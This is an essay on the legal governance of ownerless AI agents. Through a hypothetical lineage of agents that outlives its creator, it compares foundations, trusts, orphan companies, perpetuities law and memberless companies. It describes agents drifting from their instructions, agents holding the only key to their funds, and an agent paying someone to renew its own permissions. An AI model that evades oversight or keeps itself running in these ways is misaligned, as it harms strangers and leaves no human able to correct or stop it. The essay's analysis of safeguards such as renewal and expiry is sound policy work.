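Mara could have created a Swiss foundation during her lifetime or in her will. A foundation can act only through its board, according to the government guide *Foundations* (kmu.admin.ch). The *Swiss Civil Code of 10 December 1907* (droit-bilingue.ch, 1907) requires the commercial register entry to name the board's members. Mara would have needed to state a purpose beyond the agents' survival, because Swiss lawyers generally reject foundations that exist only for their own sake.

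Public authorities supervise most foundations. The table shows what the code provides when something goes wrong. It relies on droit-bilingue.ch for Articles 83d, 84a and 85 and on Lawbrary for Article 84.

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| The foundation has no board, or an improperly constituted one | The supervisor can set a deadline for correcting this, or appoint a board or an administrator |
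| The foundation cannot organise itself effectively | The supervisor transfers its assets to another foundation with similar aims |
| The foundation is about to become insolvent | The board must tell the supervisor, which can act itself or notify a court if the board does nothing |
| The foundation's structure urgently threatens its assets or aims | A public authority can change the structure |
| The board breaks the law or the charter | The founder, donors, beneficiaries, creditors and past or present board members can complain to the supervisor |

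The foundation pays for any administrator the supervisor appoints, so taxpayers need not cover the cost as long as the foundation has money. Creditors can also complain to the supervisor. Once a court had awarded the stranger damages against a foundation that ran D, the stranger would be a creditor and could ask the supervisor to stop the board from letting D cause another loss.

The supervisor has broad powers but few staff. The federal authority, the FSAF, had 26 employees, equivalent to 21 full-time staff, to oversee 5,281 foundations at the end of 2023. If each full-time employee spent 1,800 hours a year on supervision, each foundation would get about seven hours of attention a year. Supervisors can also exempt a foundation from having outside auditors. *Swiss Foundations* (Jakob 2022) lists their tools, from reminders and reprimands to removing board members as a last resort. But supervisors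 may only check whether a board has acted lawfully, and must respect its discretion. A board that lawfully chose a reckless trading strategy for D might hear nothing from its supervisor until after the loss.

### Orphan companies

Banks use trusts to create companies that nobody owns in the usual sense. Conyers (2022) lists protecting lenders among the uses of Cayman trusts. A bank that wants to raise money against its mortgages can sell them to a new company, which pays for them by issuing bonds. If the bank owned that company, the bank's bankruptcy might bankrupt the company too, so a professional trustee holds the company's shares, usually on trust for charity. Bankers call this an orphan company. An administration firm supplies its directors, and contracts written at the start determine almost everything it does.

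The charity's role can be nominal. Northern Rock, a British bank that collapsed in 2007, had raised tens of billions of pounds through a structure called Granite. The named charity, a small group in north-east England for people with Down's syndrome, did not know that Granite was using its name, so it could not realistically have overseen the directors.

An orphan company that owned A would have stayed open after Mara died, because the trustee could have appointed a new director. There would also have been people to pursue legally. Blycha and colleagues argue that a company's responsibility remains tied to identifiable humans, because it acts through its directors, who can be personally liable. In Australia, an "officer" includes anybody who takes part in the company's decisions or can significantly affect its finances, whatever their title. Decentralised autonomous organisations come closest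 to breaking this link, but the places that recognise them in law still require human input and registration.

### Rajagopalan's argument about officeholders

The economist Shruti Rajagopalan generalises the point in a 2026 article, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. For two thousand years, the law has let non-human things own property and appear in court, but always through human officeholders whom it "can locate, question, prosecute, and replace". AI agents, by contrast, act in the world without any legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is responsible for them.

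| Non-human holder of rights or property | Who acts for it | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Hindu idol | A manager, the shebait | A court |
| Waqf, an Islamic endowment | A manager, the mutawalli | A judge or public authority |
| The Whanganui River in New Zealand | A two-person office, Te Pou Tupua | The government and the river's Māori tribes, which choose its members |
| Swiss foundation | Its board | The supervisor |

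A Hindu idol can own land, take on debts and go to court (Das Acevedo 2023, *Deities' Rights?*). In 1925 the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for India, considered a Calcutta family's quarrel over whether one member could move the family idol to his own house when his turn came to worship it. The idol's managers had interests of their own, so the court found another human, with no stake in the quarrel, to represent the idol.

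Rajagopalan concludes that making AI agents legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient. If D became a legal person, the stranger could name it as a defendant and might collect D's $60,000. But D would still have no representative to receive the court papers, and the court would have no one it could order to switch D off.

She divides agents into those that one firm builds and deploys, those with a separate but known developer and deployer, and those with no known developer or deployer. She finds that agency law, product liability, negligence and two forms of liability without fault all fail for the third group, because no responsible person is present. D doesn't fit this scheme neatly. The stranger can identify Mara and her company, but Mara is dead and the company has dissolved, so a way to replace a responsible person is more useful than a way to find one.

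Her remedy borrows from the rules for ships, aircraft, drones, driverless cars and trucking firms. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, a traceable record over the agent's life, and a power to suspend it. These would have to be in place before an agent became ownerless, so they would do little about ownerless agents already running.

Roman law offers a partial counterexample to her history. When a Roman died, time could pass before an heir accepted the estate, and until then lawyers called it a "lying" inheritance. Its slaves kept working and could acquire property for it, although it had no living owner and often no manager. That is uncomfortably close to C's position, except that the Romans expected an heir to turn up soon and take on the debts along with the property.

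### Officeholders who do nothing

Naming someone in a register is only useful if that person does the job. When New York's attorney general sued the Donald J. Trump Foundation, a charity, in 2018, its board had not met since 1999. The man listed as treasurer told investigators he hadn't known he was on the board. In 2019 a judge ordered Trump to pay $2 million to charities for misusing the foundation. The attorney general could find and question everybody involved, as Rajagopalan's argument requires, but nobody did so until nearly two decades after the board stopped meeting.

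Disputes can paralyse a board too. The Swiss-based Tezos Foundation raised about $232 million in 2017 to develop a blockchain. The project's designers, Kathleen and Arthur Breitman, fell out publicly with the board's president, Johann Gevers, and accused him of trying to enrich himself, which he denied. The Breitmans could not dismiss him because a foundation has no owners. He left in February 2018, about four months after the quarrel became public. If a dispute kept a board from supervising an AI agent for that long, the agent could do a great deal of damage.

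Even a court judgment against passive officeholders may be overturned on appeal. The two directors of Weavering, a Cayman hedge fund, were the brother and stepfather of the man running it, and they signed whatever he sent them. After the fund collapsed, a Cayman judge ordered each of them to pay $111 million. An appeal court reversed this in 2015 because the fund's rules excused directors from liability for anything short of wilful neglect or default, and it thought the two men had only been negligent.

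Governments sometimes appoint guardians who have already failed at the job. In 2017 a court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons and made senior officials their guardians. The state appealed, asking among other things whether the officials would have to compensate the families of people who drowned in a flood. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months. Brensing, who campaigns for legal personhood for animals and AI systems, blames the ruling's failure on the choice of guardians, since the same administration had overseen ineffective pollution control for decades.

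These cases don't refute Rajagopalan, because somebody could eventually question or replace the people in office. But they suggest that a steward for an AI lineage needs a routine that exposes neglect early. For example, the renewable wallet permissions that might have stopped D could depend on the steward confirming each month that they had reviewed the agents' activity. The permissions would then lapse if the steward died, though a lazy steward could still confirm without looking.

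### Could Mara have put her agents in trust?

Mara could have put parts of the agents in trust. A trust needs property, and A's wallet, its stored memory and the rights in its code would all qualify. Mara's company owned these, so the company would have had to transfer them. A's model probably belongs to the company that operates it, so the trustee would need a new contract to use it. It would have been simpler for Mara to put the shares in her own company in trust and leave A where it was, as in an orphan company.

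Whether the trust covered A's descendants would depend on when Mara signed the deed. If a trustee holds a flock of sheep, the lambs belong to the trust as well. Similarly, if A had gone into trust in 2027, before it created any agents, the money it gave to B and C would still have been trust money, and so would whatever B passed on to D, even though D ran on a different model. But if Mara had waited until 2029 and listed only A, the wallets that B and C already had would have stayed outside the trust. A careful deed would cover every agent that A or its descendants had created or would create, and everything those agents held. It still wouldn't cover a fork that an outsider made from a copy of A's memory and paid for with their own money.

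Owning an agent also doesn't guarantee control of it, so a sensible trustee would refuse any agent whose wallet it could not freeze.

The trust would have had a clear advantage over the sale to Firm F, because trustees have a duty to find and secure everything that belongs to the trust. A new trustee would have had to ask what A had created and where its money had gone, whereas F had little reason to look. A trustee that ran the agents would also have given D a user who could be liable for it, which D lacked by 2034.

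### What a trustee would owe the stranger

A trust is not a legal person, so people harmed by its activities sue the trustee. At common law the trustee is personally liable, but may recover the damages from the trust if it acted properly. If the trust runs out of money, the trustee pays the rest. In *Benett v Wyndham* (1862), woodcutters working on a trust estate dropped a branch on a passer-by and broke his leg. The trustee had to pay damages, and the court let him recover them from the estate.

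Most American states have softened this by adopting some form of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law. Under the code, a trustee is personally liable for a wrong committed in running the trust only if personally at fault. Otherwise, the victim can collect only from the trust.

Suppose the trust holds A, worth $200,000, and also C's $300,000 and D's $60,000, and that the trustee can reach all of it. Suppose too that a court holds D's user liable for the whole $900,000 loss.

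| Situation | Cost to the trust | Cost to the trustee | Stranger recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Trust Code, trustee not at fault | $560,000 | $0 | $560,000 |
| Common law, trustee acted properly | $560,000 | $340,000 | $900,000 |
| Either rule, trustee at fault | $0 | $900,000 | $900,000 |

The last two rows assume that the trustee can pay. A trustee might be at fault if it ignored complaints about D or never checked what D was doing. The deed can excuse a trustee from liability to the beneficiaries for carelessness, but it cannot take away the rights of a stranger who never agreed to it.

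Few professionals would accept the post on the common-law terms. A trustee charging 1% a year on $560,000 would earn $28,000 over the five years from 2029 to 2034. A $900,000 loss would exceed the trust's assets by $340,000, so a 10% chance of one would cost the trustee an expected $34,000, before counting any work. The American rule makes the job attractive by leaving the stranger, rather than the trustee, to bear the $340,000 shortfall. An orphan company has much the same effect, because the company owes the damages and the trustee is only a shareholder.

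The American rule is probably better for this purpose. If trustees had to pay even when they had been careful, most lineages would have no trustee, and then the stranger would have nobody to sue and there would be no one to switch D off. But the rule is only worth having if courts find a trustee who never checks on the agents at fault.

### When no one is left

Property that has lost its owner usually goes to the state. In England, ownerless property that passes to the Crown is called bona vacantia, Latin for "vacant goods" (Government Legal Department, *Bona Vacantia*). It includes the estates of people who die without a will or known relatives, and HMRC's *DMBM585315* puts the number of solvent estates of this kind at about 2,000 a year. It also includes the assets of dissolved companies and, according to Access to Law's *Bona Vacantia*, of failed trusts. Under a related rule called escheat,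 land returns to the Crown as its ultimate owner.

If Mara's company had been English, whatever the liquidator missed would have passed to the Crown in 2030, automatically and without anyone in government knowing. That could include C's and D's wallets, since the money in them probably came from the company. But the Crown would not have taken on the company's debts. The Government Legal Department's *Bona vacantia dissolved companies (BVC1)* (2022) says that a company's liabilities are normally extinguished when it dissolves. The department can sell what it receives, but its *Buy intellectual property (BVC8)* warns that the department does not guarantee buyers good title to a dissolved company's intellectual property.

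The Crown can also refuse the property. Its officials usually disclaim assets that have little value, carry potential liabilities or are the subject of a dispute, and all three would be true of D after the loss. Under *Part 31 Dissolution and restoration to the register* (2023), they have three years to disclaim an asset from when they learn that the Crown may own it. Someone with an interest in the property can apply in writing for a decision, which cuts the time to twelve months unless a court extends it. The law treats a disclaimed asset as if it had never passed to the Crown, so the Crown could disclaim D after the loss and be treated as never having owned it.

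The High Court of Justice's *Robert Lulham & Anor v The Crown State Commissioners* (2025) shows how this can leave property with nobody managing it. A couple's company owned the freehold of a house in Maidstone where they held leases on two flats. The company failed to file its annual returns, and the registrar dissolved it in 2010 without the couple realising. When the Crown disclaimed the freehold in 2022, the land went back to the Crown by escheat, which the judge called a "boomerang effect". The Crown Estate, which handles such land, then declined to do anything that might look like managing or owning it, because it did not want to be the "guarantor of last resort" for failed companies. The judge rejected the couple's claim to the freehold under the Companies Act, partly because owning a company's shares does not give anyone an interest in its property.

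English law would still give the stranger a better chance than the American deadlines for dissolved companies. People with claims against a dissolved company generally have six years from its dissolution to ask a court to restore it. If the company dissolved on 1 May 2030, the stranger would have until 1 May 2036, almost two years after D caused the loss. A restored company gets back any property the Crown still holds, or the proceeds, minus costs, if the Crown has sold it. C's $300,000 might then be available, though the stranger would face the same problems of proof and access as in an American receivership.

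American states also take unclaimed property, but they rely mostly on banks and other holders to report dormant accounts and hand over the money. No such business holds C's wallet if C's software has the only key, and the wallet is not dormant while the agent keeps trading.

The English rules also discourage the state from stopping a dangerous agent. The Crown gives up its right to disclaim property if it takes possession, so officials who seized D's keys to shut it down might then be unable to disown D. This matters more for a program that is still working than for a derelict house. Parliament could fix this quite easily by letting officials suspend an ownerless agent without that counting as taking possession.

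## Dead-hand control: how long a dead person's instructions may bind

A trustee or a foundation's board keeps a living person in charge, but that person may still have to follow a dead person's instructions. Mara wrote A's instructions in 2027. If A passed them to B and B passed them to D, they still shaped what D did in 2034, five years after her death. Lawyers call this dead-hand control, the power of a dead person's instructions to govern living people's property and conduct. English judges began to limit it in the seventeenth century, and American legislatures have removed many of the limits over the last forty years.

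### Why the law limits the dead

One reason is that circumstances change. The newspaper owner Joseph Pulitzer told his family to keep *The World* going for higher motives than profit. After his death the paper began to lose money, and his trustees and the courts had to guess what he would have wanted, as Murphy (2025) recounts in *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* A New York court let the trustees sell it in 1931.

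The living also have claims. *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* (Dukeminier and Krier, 2003) quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that "The earth belongs always to the living generation". The property scholar Lewis Simes argued more practically that if one generation ties up all the existing capital, later generations can leave their children only what they save from their own income.

An older worry is that a dead person's instructions may lock property out of use. For about two centuries after 1285, English families could hold land under an entail, which passed it down the family line and prevented each holder from selling it outright. Dukeminier and Krier think this worry hardly matters for modern trusts, because a trustee can nearly always sell one asset and buy another. It matters again when an agent's software holds the only key to its money. C can trade with its $300,000, but no living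 person can put the money to a different use.

The best defence of honouring dead people's instructions is that it helps people while they are alive. A mother with a disabled son can save for him and worry less if she knows the trustee will keep to her plan. Thomas Gallanis, whose argument Dukeminier and Krier set out, adds that many heirs, including those with creditors and those who are bad with money, would rather have money in trust than own it outright. Artists may care as much about their work as parents do about their savings. *A Will for Willa Cather* (Simmons 2018) answers several objections to letting artists leave directions, such as a ban on turning a novel into an animated film.

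By contrast, *The Invisible Hand from the Grave* (2019) argues that there is no principled case for posthumous rights to wealth. This does not defeat the practical defence, which depends on the interests of the living and not on any right of the dead. But that defence gets weaker over time, because the mother cares a great deal about what happens to her son in 30 years and probably much less about who gets the money in 300. It is also weaker for an agent's instructions than for a legacy, because a foolish instruction to D can cost a stranger $900,000, while a foolish legacy mostly disappoints the family.

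### The rule against perpetuities

The main limit on dead-hand control is the rule against perpetuities. At common law, an interest in property is valid only if it must vest, if at all, within 21 years after the death of some person who was alive when the interest was created. An interest vests when its owner is known and the owner's right to the property doesn't depend on any unmet condition. The person whose death starts the 21 years is called a "life in being" or "measuring life".

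The words "if at all" allow a gift to depend on something that may never happen, as long as the matter will be settled by the deadline. Lawyers find the rule notoriously hard to state. *Misstatements of the Rule Against Perpetuities by Experts* (1986) criticizes even John Chipman Gray, who wrote the classic book on it.

Two examples come from the Ministry of Justice's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* (2009), the official notes to the current English statute. In the first, a man leaves property to the first of his friend's children to reach 21. This gift is valid because any child of the friend will reach 21 within 21 years of the friend's death or not at all. In the second, he leaves it to the first of them to become a doctor, and none of them is a doctor yet. At common law this gift is void merely because one of them might qualify 30 years after the friend's death.

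Many places have softened this rule with a reform called "wait and see", which Pennsylvania adopted by statute in 1947. Under it, a court waits to find out whether a gift actually vests too late, rather than striking it down because it might.

A separate rule limits how long a private purpose trust may last. According to the New Law Journal, much of the confusion about perpetuities comes from treating the two rules as one. A trust to look after a grave has no beneficiary whose interest could vest, so courts limit its duration instead. The English reform of 2009 did not change this limit, so even if a trust to keep agent A running were valid in England, it could not use the longer period that now applies to gifts.

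American law is looser. The suggested limit in the Uniform Trust Code is 21 years for most private purpose trusts, but states can choose longer periods, and a trust for a pet lasts until the animal dies. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, thinks the law most likely permits a trust to maintain an AI companion forever. She sees the traditional requirement that a trust have a beneficiary as a way to ensure that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. On that view, the length of such a trust is less worrying than the possibility that nobody could challenge the trustee.

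### Why measuring lives are human

Dukeminier and Krier trace the use of lives as a time limit to the worries of landowning fathers. A father could judge which of his living relatives were fit to manage the family land, but he knew nothing about relatives not yet born. Judges therefore let his decisions bind the people he could have known. They later extended the limit to cover the next generation's childhood, and this extension became a fixed 21 years.

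Human lives also end within a fairly predictable time, and deaths are usually recorded. Lawyers have relied on this to make instructions bind for as long as they can. Watt (2016), in *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, describes clauses that count 20 or 21 years from the death of the last living descendant of a king or queen, since genealogists keep track of royal families. A clause that used everyone alive at the donor's death failed for uncertainty. The New York State Senate's *Rule against perpetuities* similarly rules out lives so numerous, or chosen in such a way, that proving when they ended would be unreasonably difficult.

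In *Re Kelly* (1932), an Irish court considered whether a man's dogs could be measuring lives. The judge held that only human lives count, pointing out that people could otherwise use carp or tortoises to tie up property for more than a century.

An AI almost certainly cannot be a measuring life, though legal writers seem to have said almost nothing about the question. The *Statutory rule against perpetuities* in the Nevada Revised Statutes requires a "natural person then alive", and other states require an "individual", which here means a human being. Making A a legal person would not change this, because companies are already legal persons and cannot be measuring lives either.

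An AI would also be a worse choice than a tortoise, because someone could pause A, keep its files for 200 years and start it again. Arbel and colleagues point out that AIs can copy, split and merge at will, so a court might not be able to say when A's life had ended. *Perpetuities via Frozen Embryos?*, a post by the blogger jefftk, describes the nearest human parallel. The rule counts an unborn child as a life in being. If that includes frozen embryos, a trust could last for ever by naming one and requiring that it stay frozen. Nobody had tried this in court when he wrote the post.

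### A gift that waits for the last agent to stop

Suppose that in 2027 Mara puts $100,000 in trust for whoever owns her childhood home on the day A's last descendant shuts down. She names herself as the only measuring life. She dies in 2029, so the period ends in 2050.

At common law, however, the gift is void from the start, because a descendant of A might still be running in 2051. The year 2050 matters only where courts wait to see what happens. Mara could have saved the gift by adding a condition that the shutdown happen within 21 years of her death. Newer statutes either replace the life with a fixed number of years or allow a fixed number as an alternative.

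| Rule | Latest date for a gift made in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Common law | None, because the gift is void at once |
| Common-law period with wait and see | 2050 |
| US uniform rule, 90 years | 2117 |
| England and Wales, 125 years | 2152 |
| Nevada, 365 years | 2392 |
| Minnesota, 500 years | 2527 |
| South Dakota, no rule | No limit |

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Statutory rule against perpetuities* follows the uniform rule. A gift is valid if it satisfies the common-law test or actually vests within 90 years. The drafters chose 90 years because a waiting period measured by human lives would average roughly that long. If A still had a descendant running in 2117, a court would rewrite the gift to follow Mara's plan as closely as the limit allowed.

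In England and Wales, the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* sets a period of 125 years, even if the donor specifies a different one. The period normally starts when the document takes effect. If Mara had made the gift in her will, the period would have started at her death and ended in 2154.

A gift like this also gives people odd incentives. Under the version that ends in 2050, the owner of the house would want to find C and D and shut them down. But if the gift failed, the $100,000 would normally go back to Mara's estate and then to her heirs, so an heir could profit by renting a cheap server and keeping one obscure descendant running until the deadline passed.

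### How perpetual trusts spread

The common-law rule against perpetuities has had no effect in South Dakota since 1983 (South Dakota Codified Laws, *Rule against perpetuities not in force*). Minnesota extended its limit from 90 years to 500 for trusts created from August 2025. According to Gislason & Hunter's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota*, over 30 other states already allowed more than 90 years. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities*, courts must still rewrite failed gifts to fit within 90 years, so it is unclear what a judge should do with a failed gift in 2527.

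States made the change mostly because of tax. In 1986 Congress began taxing wealth that skips a generation but exempted a fixed sum, which could stay untaxed for as long as state law let a trust last. Three states had allowed perpetual trusts before then, and Dukeminier and Krier report that people seldom created them. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, found that through 2003 abolishing the rule increased a state's reported trust assets by an average of $6 billion, or 20%. This is good evidence that states gained business by dropping the rule, but it is weak evidence that people want to control their distant descendants, since the trusts also saved tax. A state that limited how long AI agents could run might likewise lose business to one that didn't.

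Perpetual trusts may be less secure than their sellers suggest. Horowitz and Sitkoff (2014), in *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts*, point out that nine state constitutions forbid "perpetuities", yet five of those states have statutes that purport to allow perpetual trusts. The American Law Institute has proposed restoring a limit, so that conditional gifts could benefit only people born up to two generations after the donor. Shepard, in *Which the Deader Hand?*, opposes this as a revival of a rule from a very different age.

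Two generations is a reasonable measure of time for people, but it would work badly for agents. Spore.fun produced five generations of agents in less than five months, and a coding agent can create a helper that creates another helper within minutes. A two-generation limit would not have covered D, which is only two generations below A.

### How courts rewrite a dead person's wishes

A trust that may last for centuries needs some way to change. Courts may change the terms of a charitable trust when its original purpose becomes impossible or impractical, under a doctrine called cy-près, from the Law French for "as near as possible". Adam Hirsch, reviewing the historian Lawrence Friedman's work on perpetuity for Jotwell, explains that the donor must have had a general charitable intent, meaning that they would rather see the gift change than fail. Judges find this intent even when it is improbable,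 for example to remove a bigoted donor's racial restrictions. According to Hirsch, courts presume this intent under the Uniform Trust Code, and after 21 years nobody can rebut the presumption.

Courts do not rewrite a gift just because the money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck left a fortune to help the needy in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the country. Its value rose sharply after her death, and the trustees wanted to spend some of it in neighbouring counties, but in 1986 a judge refused to allow it.

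Under the traditional American rule of deviation, a judge can let the trustee of a private trust depart from its terms if circumstances the settlor did not anticipate would otherwise defeat or substantially impair the trust's purposes. Making the beneficiaries better off is not enough. Dukeminier and Krier think this rule is outmoded and prefer the English approach. Since 1958, English courts have been able to approve a change on behalf of children and the unborn if it benefits them, and the settlor's wishes are only one consideration.

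If Mara had put her agents in trust, a steward might have used one of these powers to change their instructions. But judges using these powers mainly consider what the settlor wanted and what would help the beneficiaries. A judge who amended an agent's instructions would also need to consider people like the stranger, who is neither settlor nor beneficiary.

### Agents that obey and agents that drift

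Suppose Mara told A to pay a tenth of its earnings into a cancer charity's wallet and to have every agent it created do the same. The charity closes in 2031, and a thief gets the wallet's key. If C follows Mara's instructions exactly, it keeps paying the thief. D, by contrast, does not carry out Mara's instructions, because B left out the charity when it wrote D's instructions and told D simply to make as much money as possible.

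C's instructions are out of date, and cy-près is a good model for updating them, since a judge could pick a similar charity. Changing Mara's instructions would not affect D, which no longer follows them. D is more like a trustee who ignores the trust deed. The usual remedy is a lawsuit, which requires someone to sue and an original text to compare with the trustee's conduct.

Small changes to an instruction add up over generations. If each new agent had a 95% chance of receiving an instruction unchanged, the instruction would have a 77% chance of surviving five generations intact and a 36% chance of surviving 20. Copying the text exactly, as Automaton does with its fixed constitution, would prevent this loss. But exact copying also preserves any mistakes in the text, and an agent may interpret the same words differently after it changes models.

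Murphy and a colleague have proposed a "settlor-trained AI" that might help with both problems. Before she died, Mara would train a model on her emails, journals and answers to hypothetical questions. Software cannot legally be a trustee, so the trustee would be a company whose human manager had to follow the model's directions. When the charity closed, the manager could ask the model where Mara would have wanted the money to go.

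Catanzaro (2024), in *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, calls such systems a new kind of perpetuity and wants lawmakers to reconsider their decisions to weaken the rule against perpetuities. I think this worry is justified if the model's answers are binding. The model could only predict what Mara would have said given what she knew in 2029, and its answers would look like fresh decisions even though nobody alive had made them. It would be safer to treat the answers as advice, because a steward could compare them with what D was doing and notice the drift.

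### Expiry, renewal and amendment

There are at least three ways to stop old instructions from binding for ever. The instructions could expire on a fixed date, lapse unless a living person renews them, or continue until a court amends them. The table applies each option to Mara's agents. It assumes a five-year expiry or yearly renewal, with a wallet that freezes when the instructions lapse.

| | Fixed expiry | Renewal | Amendment |
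|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The agents stop in 2032 | The agents stop by 2030 | The agents carry on |
| C's payments to the thief | Continue until 2032 | Never begin, unless someone renews C | Continue until a court changes them |
| D's loss in 2034 | Prevented | Prevented, unless someone renews D | Not prevented, unless someone applies in time |
| Reaches descendants if | They inherit A's date | They need a renewal of their own | Someone can change their instructions |

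A fixed end date works only if descendant agents inherit the date itself and not a new five-year period. If B created D in 2029 and D got its own five years, D could run until 2034 and, just before it stopped, create an agent that ran until 2039.

Trust lawyers have faced this problem with trusts that give someone a power to choose which members of a family will receive the property. In England, if that person uses the power to create new interests, the 125-year limit still runs from the document that first granted the power. Delaware used to start a new period each time someone used such a power, so a family could extend a trust indefinitely by granting one power after another. The English approach is the better model for agents.

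Yearly renewal would have made the liquidator's incomplete list much less dangerous. If the liquidator had renewed only A, then B, C and D would have lost access to their money. D might have used its $60,000 to pay someone to renew its permission, but the stranger would then have had a living person to sue. Renewal still depends on a steward who checks what they are approving.

Having a court amend the instructions is slow and expensive. Somebody has to notice the problem and hire a lawyer, and the court may need to appoint representatives for people who cannot speak for themselves. The order also has to reach someone who can carry it out, and in D's case there may be nobody.

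Stopping an agent when its owner dies, for example by freezing its wallet, could hurt people if the agent schedules dialysis appointments or runs a village's water pumps. Requiring renewal seems the best default for agents that hold money. Agents that others depend on should also get a grace period, which a court could extend. I would add a fixed end date, perhaps ten years after launch, so that someone has to make a new decision about the whole lineage.

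### What perpetuities law cannot do

Perpetuities law would not itself impose any of these limits, because it voids interests in property and does not halt conduct. If Mara's gift to the owner of her childhood home failed in 2050, the $100,000 would go to somebody else, and D could keep trading.

Most of what her agents do falls outside the rule. An instruction to trade shares gives nobody an interest that could vest. The English statute applies almost entirely to property in trust, and the uniform American rule mostly covers gifts, whereas C's money came from its parent's business and its own trading. At 5.3% a year, the long-run rate for American shares that Dukeminier and Krier use, C's $300,000 would grow to about $52 million in a century, before inflation, without breaking any perpetuities rule.

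Experience suggests C would do less well. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant, directed in his will that the income from his fortune should accumulate for as long as the law allowed. His contemporaries feared the trust would concentrate dangerous amounts of wealth in private hands. According to Hirsch, it ended 63 years after it began and was worth only slightly more than at the start. Lawsuits reduced its capital, and its investments were as exposed to risk as anyone else's. Thellusson's relatives could sue his trustees, but C has no trustees, and few people know it exists.

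## Companies run by AI, with and without human owners

C has $300,000 but no trustee, and as software it has no standing in court. To fix this, some proposals would put agents like C inside companies, which can own money, owe debts and be sued in their own names. The proposals differ on whether such a company needs human owners, and on how much those owners should pay when it does harm. Roman lawyers worked on a similar problem about owners two thousand years ago.

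### The Roman peculium

Roman law treated enslaved people as property, so they could own nothing. A master could still let an enslaved man manage and trade with a fund, called a peculium, that legally belonged to the master. Anyone who dealt with the enslaved man could sue the master, but normally only up to the value of the fund, after subtracting whatever the man owed his master. If the fund was worth 1,000 sesterces, and the man owed 200 to his master and 1,500 to a grain supplier, the supplier could recover 800.

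A master who was more closely involved had less protection. If he had authorised the deal, or had put the man in charge of a shop or a ship, he owed the whole debt. If he only knew the man was trading with the fund, he lost his priority and had to share the trading stock with the other creditors in proportion to their claims. If the whole fund was trading stock, the supplier would then get about 882 sesterces. A master who dishonestly took money out of the fund still owed that amount to its creditors.

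An enslaved man's fund could include another enslaved person, known as a vicarius, who might have a fund of his own. The jurist Ulpian reports the view that the vicarius's fund formed part of the first man's. The first man's creditors could therefore reach both funds, while the vicarius's creditors could reach only the vicarius's own fund. If Mara's agents followed this rule, with A at the top, A's creditors could also collect from C and D, but D's creditors could collect only D's $60,000.

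These limits applied to agreements. For wrongs such as theft or property damage, the master had to pay in full or hand over the wrongdoer, and this duty passed to any later master. A modern equivalent would make Firm F liable for harm that A did before 2030. American law does not usually impose such liability on the buyer of a single asset. Handing over an agent would also be a poor substitute for payment, because its owner could keep a copy.

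The legal theorist Ugo Pagallo proposed a "digital peculium" for robots in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). This fund, attached to the machine, would give victims something to claim and protect the owner from ruin. The idea makes sense when there is an owner, but D has none. A Roman who sold an enslaved man kept the man's peculium, including any vicarius in it, unless the contract provided otherwise. The liquidator's sale of A had much the same result, except that the seller then ceased to exist.

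### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law already lets software run a company that has no owner. Bayern used the limited liability company, whose owners, called members, do not normally owe its debts. They can write most of its internal rules themselves in a contract called an operating agreement. If Mara had followed this route in 2027, she would have taken these steps:

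1. Form a limited liability company and become its only member.
2. Adopt an operating agreement that commits the company to whatever lawful actions A's software selects.
3. Transfer the wallet, the memory and the rights in the code to the company.
4. Withdraw as a member, without a replacement.

A would still not be a legal person, but it would control one. The company could hold the money, sign contracts and hire a lawyer. LoPucki (2018) explains in *Algorithmic Entities* that it could also form more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them. Bayern compares legal personhood to fire because it "can be granted by anyone who already has it".

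The main objection is that the statutes do not let a company continue indefinitely without members. Under the uniform act that many states have copied, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replies that an operating agreement can override most of the act's rules, and that the act does not list this rule among the exceptions. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about the legal status of autonomous systems, answered in 2018 that Bayern had misread the statutes. Delaware's statute lets a company survive the loss of its last member if somebody joins within 90 days, or within another period set by the agreement. It is unclear whether judges would accept a period as long as 500 years.

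Scherer is probably right about how a court would rule, because a judge would be reluctant to infer from a gap in a list that legislators wanted companies without owners. But such a ruling might not matter much, because two companies could each be the other's only member, so that both always had a member without any human owning either. To prevent this, a statute would have to require a human somewhere up the chain of ownership.

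A memberless company would also be hard to close. Under the uniform act, a court can dissolve a company whose business is unlawful if a member asks it to, but this company would have no members. A state can dissolve a company that stops paying its annual fees, but an agent with money can pay them. If D had belonged to such a company, the stranger could have sued the company and collected up to $60,000, but D might then have earned more money and carried on.

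### Competition between jurisdictions

LoPucki argues that no single government can solve this problem. American states compete to charter companies because they earn fees from it. A company that dislikes a new rule can register elsewhere without moving its customers or servers. LoPucki thinks this competition ends in "no meaningful regulation at all". Delaware requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to be human, but an algorithm can lawfully control most other kinds of company, in the United States and abroad.

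Governments also often don't know who controls the companies they charter. Congress tried to change this in 2021 by requiring most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. LoPucki expects algorithm-run companies to do best in crime, since software is harder to catch than a person and impossible to imprison. There is little sign of that so far, although a criminal company with anonymous owners would not disclose that software ran it.

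The history of perpetual trusts supports LoPucki's view of competition, because states gained business by dropping their limits on how long a trust could last. Argentina's recent experience is more mixed, since its government tried to attract AI companies with looser rules but partly retreated after several weeks of criticism.

### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 companies law. Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a law firm's summary, explains that a company could do business entirely through AI agents, with no employees. Such a company would have to include "Automated" in its name.

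An AI-run company could have no shareholders at all, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). But the Argentine government's draft law, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), seems to rule this out. Its first article defines a company as one or more persons who agree to contribute to a lawful activity, share the benefits and bear the losses.

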